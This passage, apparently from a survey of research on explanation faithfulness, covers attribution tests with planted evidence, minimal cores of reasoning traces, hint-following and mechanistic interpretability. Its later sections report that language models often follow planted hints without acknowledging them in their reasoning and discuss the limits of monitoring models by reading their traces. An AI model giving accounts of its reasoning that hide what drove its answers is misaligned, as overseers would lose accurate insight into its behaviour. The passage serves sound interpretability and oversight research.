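Method A scores higher on plausibility, but its explanations don't help users spot errors. Jin and colleagues would instead rate a method highly when its plausibility tracks the quality of the predictions, as method B's does. They also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations that hid unfair features increased law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

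Plausibility can mislead users even when it serves only to choose between equally faithful explanations. If "lovely" and "amber" are each enough for the model's prediction, both pass a test of sufficiency. A method that always prefers the more human-like rationale will show "lovely" and hide the model's dependence on colour, which the user most needs to know about.

Human rationales are still useful for other purposes. One is finding shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but that people wouldn't accept as reasons for it, such as the word "amber" for an aroma score. An implausible explanation can reveal a shortcut, so selecting explanation methods for plausibility would make shortcuts harder to find.

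Human rationales can also be used to train models. Jin and colleagues accept that pushing a model towards human-like explanations can improve what it learns, and BERT's results on new argument topics are an example. But they object that this doesn't make the explanation method any better at describing the model.

The third is communication. Jin and colleagues grant that plausible explanations are easier to understand, though they think explanations can be understandable in other ways. The study of short rationales supports some concern for readers, since a faithful rationale is of little use if nobody can interpret it. But a method can add context to make a rationale more readable without changing which words it identifies as the ones the model used. For "life-affirming", it would show the "not" as context and state that the model's prediction didn't need it.

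### Tests with planted evidence

Looking for shortcuts works only if the explanation method can find them. Ordinary data can't be used to test this, because nobody knows in advance what a model has learned to use. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) therefore altered the data so that any accurate model must use evidence they had planted.

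Their experiments with images used photographs of birds, in pairs of species that are easy to confuse:

1. Reassign every label by the toss of a coin, so that nothing in the original photographs predicts it.
2. Alter the photographs that now have the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, and leave the others alone.
3. Train a classifier on the result. If it is far more accurate than guessing, it must be using the alteration.
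4. Run an explanation method and measure what share of the total importance falls inside the region that the alteration can affect.

The coin toss is essential because without it, a model could ignore the watermark and recognise the birds. If the researchers kept each original label with a probability of 0.8, a model could reach 80% accuracy from the birds alone. A model with 95% accuracy would then have to use the watermark to some extent, but it might also use the birds. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of flaw in an earlier test, which paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds and treated the background as the only correct explanation. A model trained on those pictures could do well using the animal, the background or both.

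Step 4 applies to both classes, since a missing watermark is also evidence. If a model predicts "negative" because a corner is empty, a correct explanation should highlight that corner.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 classifiers using five kinds of image alteration, including blurring and changes in brightness. Seventy of them reached more than 95% accuracy. For those classifiers, a good explanation method should put nearly all the importance inside the altered region, but none of the five methods they tested did so consistently. SHAP did best, putting on average 69% of the importance in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected at random. The methods usually did better at detecting a watermark than at detecting its absence.

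In this experiment, human rationales would be the wrong standard for judging explanations. Someone asked to identify the species would mark the bird's bill or wings, and a perfect explanation of the classifier would have almost no overlap with those marks. The low overlap would be entirely due to the model, which researchers can know here because they planted the evidence themselves.

The failures generalize to ordinary data better than a success would. If a method often misses the only useful feature in an image, its failure to highlight a hospital's timestamp on an X-ray is poor evidence that a cancer detector ignores the timestamp. But a method that passed could still fail on real X-rays, where medical signs and timestamps may both predict the diagnosis and a model may use either or both. The coin toss removes that complication from the test. The procedure also requires training a new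 model on altered data, so it tests the explanation method and can't reveal what an existing model relies on.

Even when the evidence is planted, a prediction may have more than one correct explanation. A watermark has many pixels, and any of several small groups of them may be enough for a classifier. Zhou and colleagues' test allows for this by giving full credit for importance anywhere inside the altered region.

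## Which steps of written reasoning an answer depends on

Large language models often write out a series of steps, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before they give an answer. The trace looks like an explanation of the answer. Researchers can test it much as they test the words of a review, by deleting steps and checking whether the answer changes.

When researchers delete a step of reasoning, the model may be able to work out the missing step again from the question, whereas masking "lovely" in a review removes that evidence from the input.

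### Minimal cores

Chowdhury and Manocha define the *minimal core* of a trace as the smallest subset of its steps that preserves the prediction. To test a subset, they give the model the question and only those steps, in their original order. They use two tests:

- A subset is *answer-preserving* if the model's most probable answer is the same as with the full trace.
- A subset is *distribution-preserving* if the probabilities of the candidate answers also stay close to what they were with the full trace.

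They write the stricter test as

D(p(· | x, z_S), p(· | x, z)) ≤ ε

where x is the question, z the full trace, z_S the steps that remain, and ε the tolerance. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Suppose there are two candidate answers and the full trace gives one of them a probability of 0.90. A subset that lowers this to 0.60 preserves the answer, but D is about 0.31, well above the tolerances of 0.10 and 0.05 that they tried.

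A short trace illustrates the definition. A brewery sends out three crates of 12 bottles, five bottles break, and the question is how many are left.

1. Start with the number of bottles in the crates.
2. 3 × 12 = 36 bottles.
3. So the brewery sent out 36 bottles.
4. Subtract the 5 broken ones.

Suppose a model has to answer immediately after reading the trace. It gives the answer 31 a probability of 0.9 if the trace includes step 4 and at least one of steps 2 and 3, which both state the total. Otherwise it gives 31 a probability of 0.1 and answers something else. The trace then has two minimal cores: steps 2 and 4, and steps 3 and 4.

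Chowdhury and Manocha also measure the *leave-one-out necessity* of each step:

Δₜ = loss(trace without step t) − loss(full trace)

The loss is typically the negative log probability of the full-trace answer, so a large Δₜ means that deleting the step makes that answer much less likely.

| Step deleted | Probability of 31 | Loss | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.11 | – |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 |
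| 2 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.20 |

Steps 2 and 3 each score zero for necessity because either can replace the other. Only step 4 scores above zero, although it isn't enough to produce the answer by itself. Chowdhury and Manocha acknowledge that interchangeable steps can each score low even when the answer depends on the group, so they also test subsets of steps.

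They find a core by *greedy deletion*, which works backwards from the full text, like Carter and colleagues' search through input words. Each round tests the deletion of each remaining step separately, then makes the least harmful deletion that passes the test. The search stops when no single deletion passes. A ten-step trace needs at most 55 checks, compared with 1,024 for trying every subset. As with input words, the result may not be the smallest core.

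In the bottle trace, deleting step 1, 2 or 3 is equally harmless, so the search chooses among them by their order. If it tries deleting earlier steps first, it removes steps 1 and 2 and returns steps 3 and 4. The core then includes the sentence that repeats the calculation's result but not the calculation itself.

### Results on six benchmarks

Chowdhury and Manocha tried this on four models and six sets of questions, covering school arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and everyday knowledge. These are two of their rows, for the model Qwen3-32B, and the overall averages:

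| | Steps in trace | Steps in core | Share kept | Share removed | Necessity in top three steps | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 8.7 | 4.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 10.5 | 6.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Average, all models and benchmarks | 9.9 | 5.3 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

On average, greedy deletion removed 46% of the steps and kept the answer in 86% of cases. On four of the benchmarks, removing 40% of the steps at random kept the answer only 57% of the time, compared with 84% for greedy deletion. Greedy deletion has an advantage in this comparison because it checks the answer before every cut, but the results still show that the steps aren't all equally dispensable.

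The share of removable steps depends heavily on the test. It fell from 46% to 34% under the stricter of the two distribution-preserving tests. It was 51% when the researchers treated each sentence as a step and 33% when they treated each paragraph as one. Asking the model for a concise trace lowered the share to 32%. Some steps were removable in every setting, so the traces do contain text that the models can do without.

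The top three steps have 65% of the total necessity, well above the roughly 30% they would have if it were spread evenly over 9.9 steps. Some of this concentration may come from repetition, because duplicate steps score zero and the total is then divided among the few steps that have no substitute. In the bottle trace, a single step had 100% of the necessity.

### Cores that lose the answer

The 86% figure is puzzling because every core should keep the answer. Greedy deletion removes a step only if the remaining steps pass the test, and Chowdhury and Manocha prove that it therefore always ends with a sufficient subset. They don't explain why about one in seven cores fails to keep the answer.

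Randomness is one possible cause. If a model can give different answers to the same text on different runs, a deletion may pass a check by luck, and the finished core may then fail when the researchers test it again. Each search makes dozens of checks, so there are many chances for this to happen. The other results fit this explanation. On easy problems, 91% of cores kept the answer, but only 69% did on hard ones, where answers probably vary more. The strictest distribution-preserving test, which rules out subsets that leave the model close to switching answers, raised the share of cores that kept the answer to 93%. Another possible cause is that the search and the final scoring extracted the model's answer in different ways.

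Some of the reported cores aren't sufficient, so the 46% includes deletions that changed the answer. The true share of removable steps could still be higher than 46%, because greedy deletion can stop before it reaches the smallest core.

### Two routes to the same answer

One of Chowdhury and Manocha's examples has more than one core. The problem is to find the sum of the squares of two positive numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. After an introductory remark, the trace uses the identity (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² to get 100 − 42 = 58. It then solves for the two numbers, 3 and 7, and confirms that 9 + 49 = 58. Their core keeps the three steps of the first calculation and drops the other three steps, although the second calculation also gives the answer.

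But the last two steps of the trace also lead to 58, with one step fewer than the three-step core. Either route might shrink to one step, because each ends in a step that contains the answer. If the three-step core can't lose a step, then removing the identity must have changed the model's answer even though "100 − 42 = 58" was still present, which would be surprising.

Chowdhury and Manocha acknowledge that a core need not be unique, and that deleting written steps doesn't reveal the model's exact internal computation. Yet they conclude that minimal cores isolate "the effective support underlying language-model predictions". Their results justify the weaker claim that each core is *an* effective support, and the steps outside it may contain another.

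### Unused steps and recomputed steps

If deleting a step doesn't change the answer, the model may never have used that step, or it may have used it originally and recomputed the result after the deletion. Deletion alone can't distinguish these cases. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, come closer to distinguishing them by inserting a mistake into the step instead.

They began with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, for instance by changing a 2 to a 7 or by asserting that a wrong option was right, cut off everything after it, and had the model continue from there. If the model reached the right answer anyway, the corrupted step hadn't determined it. For Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model, the share of continuations that followed the mistake to a wrong answer was:

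- 3.9% on GSM8K, where the model normally answers 86.5% of questions correctly
- 22.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where it answers 74.8% correctly
- 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where it answers 57.9% correctly

Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning constrains the answer more when the task is hard for the model. The three figures alone don't prove this, because the GSM8K mistakes were numerical and the others were verbal. So they also tried verbal mistakes on GSM8K, which misled the model only 6.5% of the time, and numerical mistakes on a multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, which misled it 64.5% of the time. But the kind of mistake seems to matter more than they acknowledge, because verbal mistakes on that same arithmetic task misled the model at most about a quarter of the time.

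Some of the wrong answers may also have had other causes. An automatic rule labelled one group of BIG-Bench Hard cases as ones where the model followed the mistake, but two people who checked a sample judged that the model had ignored the mistake in 40% of that group.

Recomputation is a likely reason why so many arithmetic steps are removable, since on GSM8K Gemma could nearly always get the right number without help from the written one. Gemma may still have used the original, correct step, because a model might copy a number that looks right and recalculate one that looks wrong. It is also unclear how often Gemma detected the mistake. Depending on its instructions, an automated judge classified between 4.0% and 89.2% of the continuations that didn't follow the mistake as silently ignoring it.

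### When no step seems to matter

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, neither delete nor alter anything. They stop a trace at some point, have the model complete it 50 times, and count how often it ends with the same answer as the original. They do this before and after each step. The importance of the step, which they call its *advantage*, is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

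where V(s) is the chance of reaching that answer from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) is the chance after adding step a.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar-looking remarks. In the first, it proposed checking the problem setup for an error, and in the second, it suggested that the coordinates of point A might be wrong. Adding the first didn't change the chance of a correct answer, but adding the second, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

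Advantage measures whether writing a step made the final answer more likely, so it can be zero even for a step the argument needs. If the model would write an equivalent step on every run, having this particular one makes no difference. In the bottle problem, a capable model that could go on writing would reach 31 from any point in the trace. Every step would then have zero advantage, even step 4, which had all the leave-one-out necessity. Leave-one-out necessity can differ from advantage because it measures whether the model can answer with the step deleted.

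Sometimes a model gives the same answer from the question alone, so the empty set of steps is sufficient and is the minimal core. Chowdhury and Manocha treat this as a degenerate case and exclude it from some of their comparisons. It is still informative, because it means a reader won't find a decisive step in the written reasoning. Greedy deletion may fail to find an empty core, because a model might answer correctly from the whole trace and from no trace but be misled by a fragment such as "Subtract the 5 broken ones".

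To find out how common empty cores are, researchers have to remove the trace and ask for the answer immediately. Du and colleagues instead let the model continue reasoning in every completion. They tracked the chance of a correct answer through traces by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with an optional "thinking" mode that can produce hundreds of steps. With thinking on, the chance was above one half from the first step to the last in 61% of traces, compared with 24% with thinking off. They say that problems where the chance stayed this high were effectively solved before the response began. But a high starting chance shows that the model reliably finds the answer by writing a trace, and it may still need that trace.

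### Whether a core works for other models

Chowdhury and Manocha also took four models from different families and gave the cores from one model to another. The receiving model kept the answer 85% of the time, compared with 88% for full traces and 64% for random subsets of the same length.

This differs sharply from what Carter and colleagues found in image classifiers, where the pixels that were enough for one network were usually useless to a near-identical one. It suggests that the support lies in the ordinary meaning of the steps, not in a quirk of the model that wrote them. But there could be a less interesting explanation: a core that contains the answer, such as "58", lets any model copy it, or the receiving model might have given the same answer without any trace. Two models that each get 85% of the questions right unaided must agree on at least 70% of them.

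The experiment doesn't test the model on the question alone, so it doesn't show how much of the 85% comes from the core. Random subsets can't replace that test, because an incomplete argument can lower the accuracy of a model that would have done well without it.

Even if the text alone leads other models to the answer, good transfer reveals little about the original model. A clear proof will lead most competent readers to its conclusion, however its author found it. Similarly, a core that leads every model to the answer gives an argument for that answer, but the model that wrote it may have reached the answer another way.

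### Tokens that are needed and tokens that are enough

The difference between necessity and sufficiency also appears inside a trace. In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-1.5B to score the individual tokens of 100 worked solutions to mathematics problems. To measure necessity, they erased the model's internal state for one token and checked how much less likely the correct answer became. To measure sufficiency, they inserted that state into a run with the question but no solution and checked how much more likely the correct answer became.

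The rankings of tokens by necessity and by sufficiency were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Their top 30% of tokens overlapped by 28%, about as much as two random rankings would. In an example about a purchase, the necessary tokens included the price, the quantity and the total, while the sufficient ones included words about buying and spending.

These results come from one small model and reference solutions. The scores concern the correct answer, which may not be the one the model would give. Altering a token's internal state also differs from deleting the token, because later tokens may already contain its information. Zhao and colleagues combine the two scores to decide which tokens to keep when they shorten a trace, which preserved accuracy better than using either score alone.

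### Explanations that models write for a choice

A language model can also explain a choice in a sentence or two, before or after making it. These rationales are often fluent and sensible, so readers may be tempted to accept them as the reason for the choice.

Wang argues against this for a related case, in which language models explain *human* decisions. Suppose a model predicts that a reviewer will give a beer four stars because she loved the smell. If she does give it four stars, the model deserves credit for the prediction. If the reason sounds right to people who know about beer, the model deserves credit for a good rationale. Neither success shows that the smell influenced her rating, because a system that predicts from the brand name and then invents a suitable reason could do equally well at both.

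Wang says that to earn credit for an explanation, researchers must state exactly what it is supposed to identify, such as the features the reviewer paid attention to. They must then find evidence that an invented rationale would be unlikely to match. For example, Wang suggests comparing the model's account with rationales written afterwards from the same choices. If readers find both equally convincing, their approval isn't evidence that either one explains the choices. Wang also wants researchers to limit their claims to the tasks and people they tested.

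The same distinctions apply when a model explains itself, but here researchers want to identify the model's own process. They are better able to do this than with the reviewer, because they can change the input and run the model again, which they can't do with a person. But asking the model for an explanation can change the choice they want to explain.

In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three models play Americans answering a survey about affordable housing near their homes. The models answered the same questions in three formats: a choice only, a choice followed by a brief explanation, or a brief explanation followed by a choice. For each model, the researchers compared 360 answers in each explanation format with the matching choice-only answers.

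| Model | Answers that differed, choice first | Answers that differed, explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

The middle column is the fairer baseline, because the models' answers could vary at random and a model that chooses first hasn't yet written its reasons. Against that baseline, writing the explanation first made a large difference for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Phi. Gemma's answers also became less supportive of the housing, by an average of 0.36 points on a four-point scale. Phi's answers moved in both directions about equally, so their average barely changed.

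Only an explanation written before the choice can have influenced it. It may well have done so, but then it belongs to a different decision from the one the model would have made without it. All three models also mentioned distance more often when the explanation came first, by between 14 and 34 percentage points, which is a reason not to treat those explanations as a record of the reasons for the direct choices. Cai and colleagues don't claim that the content of the explanations caused the changes, since their experiment can't separate the effect of content from that of format. The models also had no homes or opinions of their own to report, so the figures may differ for questions with a correct answer.

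### Whether traces disclose what influenced the answer

Researchers also add a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B, and check whether the trace mentions it. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and an honest account should mention the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often follow such hints without mentioning them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues extended the test to models trained to reason at length. Jia and Mu report that these models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time, while *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) says they did so "rarely". The rate presumably depends on the model and the hint. Also in 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no planted hint.

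Du and colleagues used their measure of importance to test the effect of a hint. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most people had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and added a hint suggesting the opposite. The share of answers that agreed with the hint rose from 37% to 95%. The share of traces with at least one step that clearly changed the chance of the final answer fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it.

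So the cue often settled the answer before the model wrote anything, and even a step that mentioned the cue could have no effect on the answer. Such a trace might still accurately report the cue's influence. A trace can also contribute to an answer without reporting what influenced it. In a long arithmetic problem, for example, the written calculation might be essential to the result even though the trace omits the hint that led the model to choose that method.

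Reading a trace is also a poor way to find the steps that contributed. Du and colleagues asked several language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The best scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models that the researchers trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum on traces with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% on traces with correct ones. The higher score on wrong answers may be partly due to an easy clue, since the important step in those traces is often the one that gives the answer.

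Traces still have some value as evidence. A trace is most likely to contain the reasoning behind an answer when the model couldn't have reached the answer without it. According to Du and colleagues, 2025 studies by Scott Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. In Du and colleagues' own experiments, with thinking off, almost all of the Qwen models' traces on hard competition problems contained at least one important step, while fewer did on easier sets. Jia and Mu also found that corrupting steps had more effect on harder tasks.

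Jia and Mu are more pessimistic about monitoring models by reading their reasoning. They argue that the trace carries no signal on easy tasks, and that on hard ones a mistake spreads before any monitor can intervene. The claim about hard tasks seems too strong, because someone who reads the finished trace before acting on the answer can still catch the mistake, even if the model has already followed it. And on easy tasks, a trace can provide leads. If it mentions a hint, researchers can remove the hint and see whether the answer changes. If the trace doesn't mention the hint, they can't conclude that the model ignored it.

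Researchers are now also testing measures of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two approaches. In one, experts label individual traces as faithful or unfaithful, and researchers check whether a measure agrees with the labels. These labels have the weakness that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in human judgements of faithfulness. The other approach uses tasks whose output shows which intermediate calculations the model must have made. This gives researchers a reference that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text.

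Some groups are trying to make traces more faithful through training, for example by strengthening their effect on the answer. If they succeed, researchers will learn about the retrained model, not the original one, as with UNIREX. Training can also make traces less faithful. Jia and Mu found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained for reasoning, followed planted mistakes less often than the other two models they tested. A model that is good at catching errors depends less on any single step it has written, so training that makes its answers more reliable can also make its traces a weaker guide to what produced them.

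## Whether the model's internal computation supplies one explanation

A prediction may have many minimal sufficient subsets of the input, but the model calculated it only once. One could argue that this calculation is the one correct explanation, and that experiments on the input are too crude to find it.

Experiments on the input miss part of how a model computes its prediction. Two programs that rate film reviews, both adapted from one of Camburu and colleagues' handwritten models, illustrate this. The *first-match program* looks for "very good", "nice" and "good", in that order, and stops at the first one it finds. It returns 0.9 for "very good", 0.7 for "nice", 0.6 for "good" and 0 if it finds none of them. The *highest-score program* looks for all three, lists the scores of those it finds and returns the highest.

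The first-match program checks the phrases in descending order of score, so both programs return the same number for every possible text, including every masked text. They therefore have the same sufficient subsets, minimal changes and Shapley values, whatever the mask and threshold. But if a review contains both "very good" and "nice", the first-match program never looks for "nice", while the highest-score program finds it and compares 0.7 with 0.9. No experiment on the text can show which program produced the 0.9. Deleting steps from a reasoning trace has the same limitation, because it also tests only inputs and outputs.

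With access to the programs themselves, researchers can change something partway through a run:

| Change inside the program | First-match program | Highest-score program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Erase the match for "very good" | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Raise the score for "nice" from 0.7 to 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Only the last change distinguishes the programs, so researchers need to choose their interventions well. Even a complete record of the run wouldn't determine whether "nice" belongs in the explanation of the 0.9. The highest-score program did process "nice", but its score wasn't the highest, so whether to include it depends on what an explanation is supposed to cover.

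### Describing what a network does

For each input, a neural network carries out a long series of multiplications and additions that gives every neuron a number, its *activation*. No line of code checks for the word "nice". Anyone who has the network can record all of the activations. This record is unique, but it is too long to understand and contains only numbers, not words, reasons or steps. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* therefore look for a simpler algorithm that the network carries out. The argument that a single calculation gives a single explanation holds only if the calculation has a single correct simplification.

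Some researchers look for a *circuit*, which *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines as a part of the network that connects input to output and is sufficient to produce a behaviour. A circuit is thus a sufficient subset of the model's neurons and connections, rather than of the input's words. Once they have found a circuit, they try to work out what its parts do.

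*Causal abstraction* works in the opposite direction. Researchers start with an algorithm and check whether the network's internal states respond to changes as the algorithm's steps would. Suppose they think that a language model adds two-digit numbers by keeping track of whether to carry a one:

1. They run the model on 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, and save the part of its internal state that is supposed to record the carry.
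2. They run it on 27 + 64, where there is a one to carry, and insert the saved part.
3. If they are right, the model should now answer 81 instead of 91.

The share of such swaps that produce the algorithm's answer is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*. The carry may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually search for it with an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They then swap one or more of those coordinates.

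### One network with thousands of descriptions

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether these methods lead to a single explanation. They used networks small enough to check every circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is "at least one, but not both", and another is "only the first, or only the second":

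| Inputs | At least one | Both | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this one network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then listed every way to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps consistent with their activations, and found 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. For causal abstraction, they tried only two of the 56 algorithms they listed for XOR. Both matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to it.

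One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1, 1 or 2 in the four rows of the table. If researchers count anything above 0.5 as "yes", the neuron computes "at least one". If they count only values above 1.5, it computes "both". The next layer may use the sum itself instead of either yes-or-no value.

Some of the 45,543 interpretations may therefore exist only because the researchers described the network in logical steps, when it works with continuous numbers. The total may also include larger versions of other circuits, because a circuit didn't have to be minimal to count. This makes the total less surprising but doesn't help anyone choose among the interpretations, since they all pass the test. Méloux and colleagues also report that more than one explanation remained even when they favored the simplest ones.

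Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four tasks. The additional tasks may leave less spare capacity for alternative circuits.

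Researchers can't list every circuit in a large network, but they can sometimes show that there are many. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They examined only its last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit through the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

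### Evidence from language models

These were toy networks, and language models might be different. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a small pilot study on three language models with one to two billion parameters. Yavuz asked two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, but a model that stopped after the first step would say Simba. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character?"). He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

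| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons switched the answer | Of those, questions where two separate subsets each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Here a switch means the model came to prefer the first-step answer to the correct one. Twelve random neurons never caused a switch. Separate subsets were more common when the model only weakly preferred the correct answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for "weakly" after seeing some of the results.

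The results show that there is often more than one way to change a model's answer, but they are weaker evidence that the model had more than one way of reaching it. Two groups of neurons that can each push a model towards "Simba" needn't both have produced its original answer, "Scar". *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) provides more direct evidence. According to Yavuz, it found structurally different circuits in large language models that were each faithful for the same task.

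The results of experiments inside a network also depend on what replaces the removed part, as they do when words are masked. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a model answered questions about capital cities, such as Paris. Zeroing 12 selected neurons weakened its preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals made almost no difference. These neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so zeroing them had removed a signal the model uses for every question, and there was no sign that they held anything specific to Paris. The zeroing result alone would normally suggest that they held the relevant facts.

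The circuit found also depends on the size of its components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components overlapped heavily between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) objects to the usual practice of finding one circuit per task, because a model may process different examples of the task in different ways. It found that circuits for variants of the same task could share few connections. Both results are reasons not to explain a single prediction with a circuit found by averaging over a task, though neither shows that a single prediction has several explanations.

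There is also evidence that circuits are stable. *Mechanism Shift* cites studies that found similar circuits in different models and at different scales. One example is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and helps the model repeat what came after it. These findings suggest that such circuits describe something real about how language models work, but they don't rule out other equally good descriptions of the same models.

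### Maps that do the algorithm's work

Causal abstraction has a further problem, because a sufficiently flexible alignment map can make a network appear to follow almost any algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers allow any reversible map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. Their proof makes five assumptions:

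- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- For every possible output, each layer has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly speaking, a complicated enough map can identify the input from a layer's state, look up what the algorithm would do after the swap, and select a state that leads to that output. The match is then no evidence about the network, because the map itself carries out the algorithm.

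This can also happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues gave language models sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The models had to say who received it. The algorithm they tested tracks the order of the names. With flexible maps, it matched the models with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task.

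### Restricting the maps

One remedy is to allow only simple maps. Linear maps, which only add up multiples of the activations, did much better in the mango experiment, coming close to a perfect match only after a model had been fully trained. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. A linear map may miss a variable that a network stores in another form.

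Linear maps can also make a model appear to use information that it doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin *Parasite Features* with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly follows "the man" with "is" and "the men" with "are". They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but isn't connected to anything after it, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. Yet a linear map can make it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb.

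In the invented figures below, g is the new neuron's activation and n is the quantity that controls the verb. The verb is plural when n is above 0. The map's two coordinates are g and n − g.

| Sentence | g | n | n − g | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −1 | 0 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −1 | −2 | is |
| The man's sentence with the woman's first coordinate | 1 | 1 | 0 | are |

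The swap raises g from −1 to 1 and keeps n − g at 0, so n also rises to 1. The verb becomes plural only because the map ties n to g. The gender neuron affects nothing, but a researcher might conclude from the swap that the model uses gender to choose the verb.

Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*, and they found examples in real models. One was in Llama 3.1 8B, where a linear map appeared to locate the carry in two-digit addition. Swapping the map's first coordinate changed the answers as expected. But when they removed the part of the activations that the map used, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. That part could control the answer without being necessary for it. (The small fall isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.)

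Stricter maps help somewhat. Maps that only rotate the activations couldn't locate a carry in this model, although Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasite features under narrower conditions. Examining what the map has combined helps more. The model really does follow the rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, and in that case the direction that distinguished the inputs also controlled the verb, whereas in the parasite features one direction distinguished the inputs and another controlled the output.

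### Predicting new cases

Another remedy is to test a description on cases that weren't used to find it. In the mango experiment, flexible maps worked on new sentences with names from the training data, but failed on sentences with new names. A description of how the model keeps track of people should work for any name, so this failure is a good reason to reject those maps.

Tests on new cases can rule out a description only if it makes a different prediction from its rivals. Changing the score for "nice" separated the two film programs, but erasing "very good" did not. In the XOR network, all 159 matches gave the right result for every swap, so more swaps of the same kind wouldn't separate them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under intervention doesn't show where in the network each of the algorithm's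 variables is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be several alignment maps between the same network and algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and requiring researchers to show that whatever it leaves out has no effect. These criteria would rule out many circuits that work only when the rest of the network is missing, but nobody has shown that they would leave exactly one explanation.

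### Accepting more than one description

A computation can have more than one correct description. The highest-score program can be described by the sentence "It returns the highest score among the phrases it finds" or by a list of the processor's instructions. Both describe the same run at different levels of detail, and which is more useful depends on whether someone wants to understand a rating or repair the processor.

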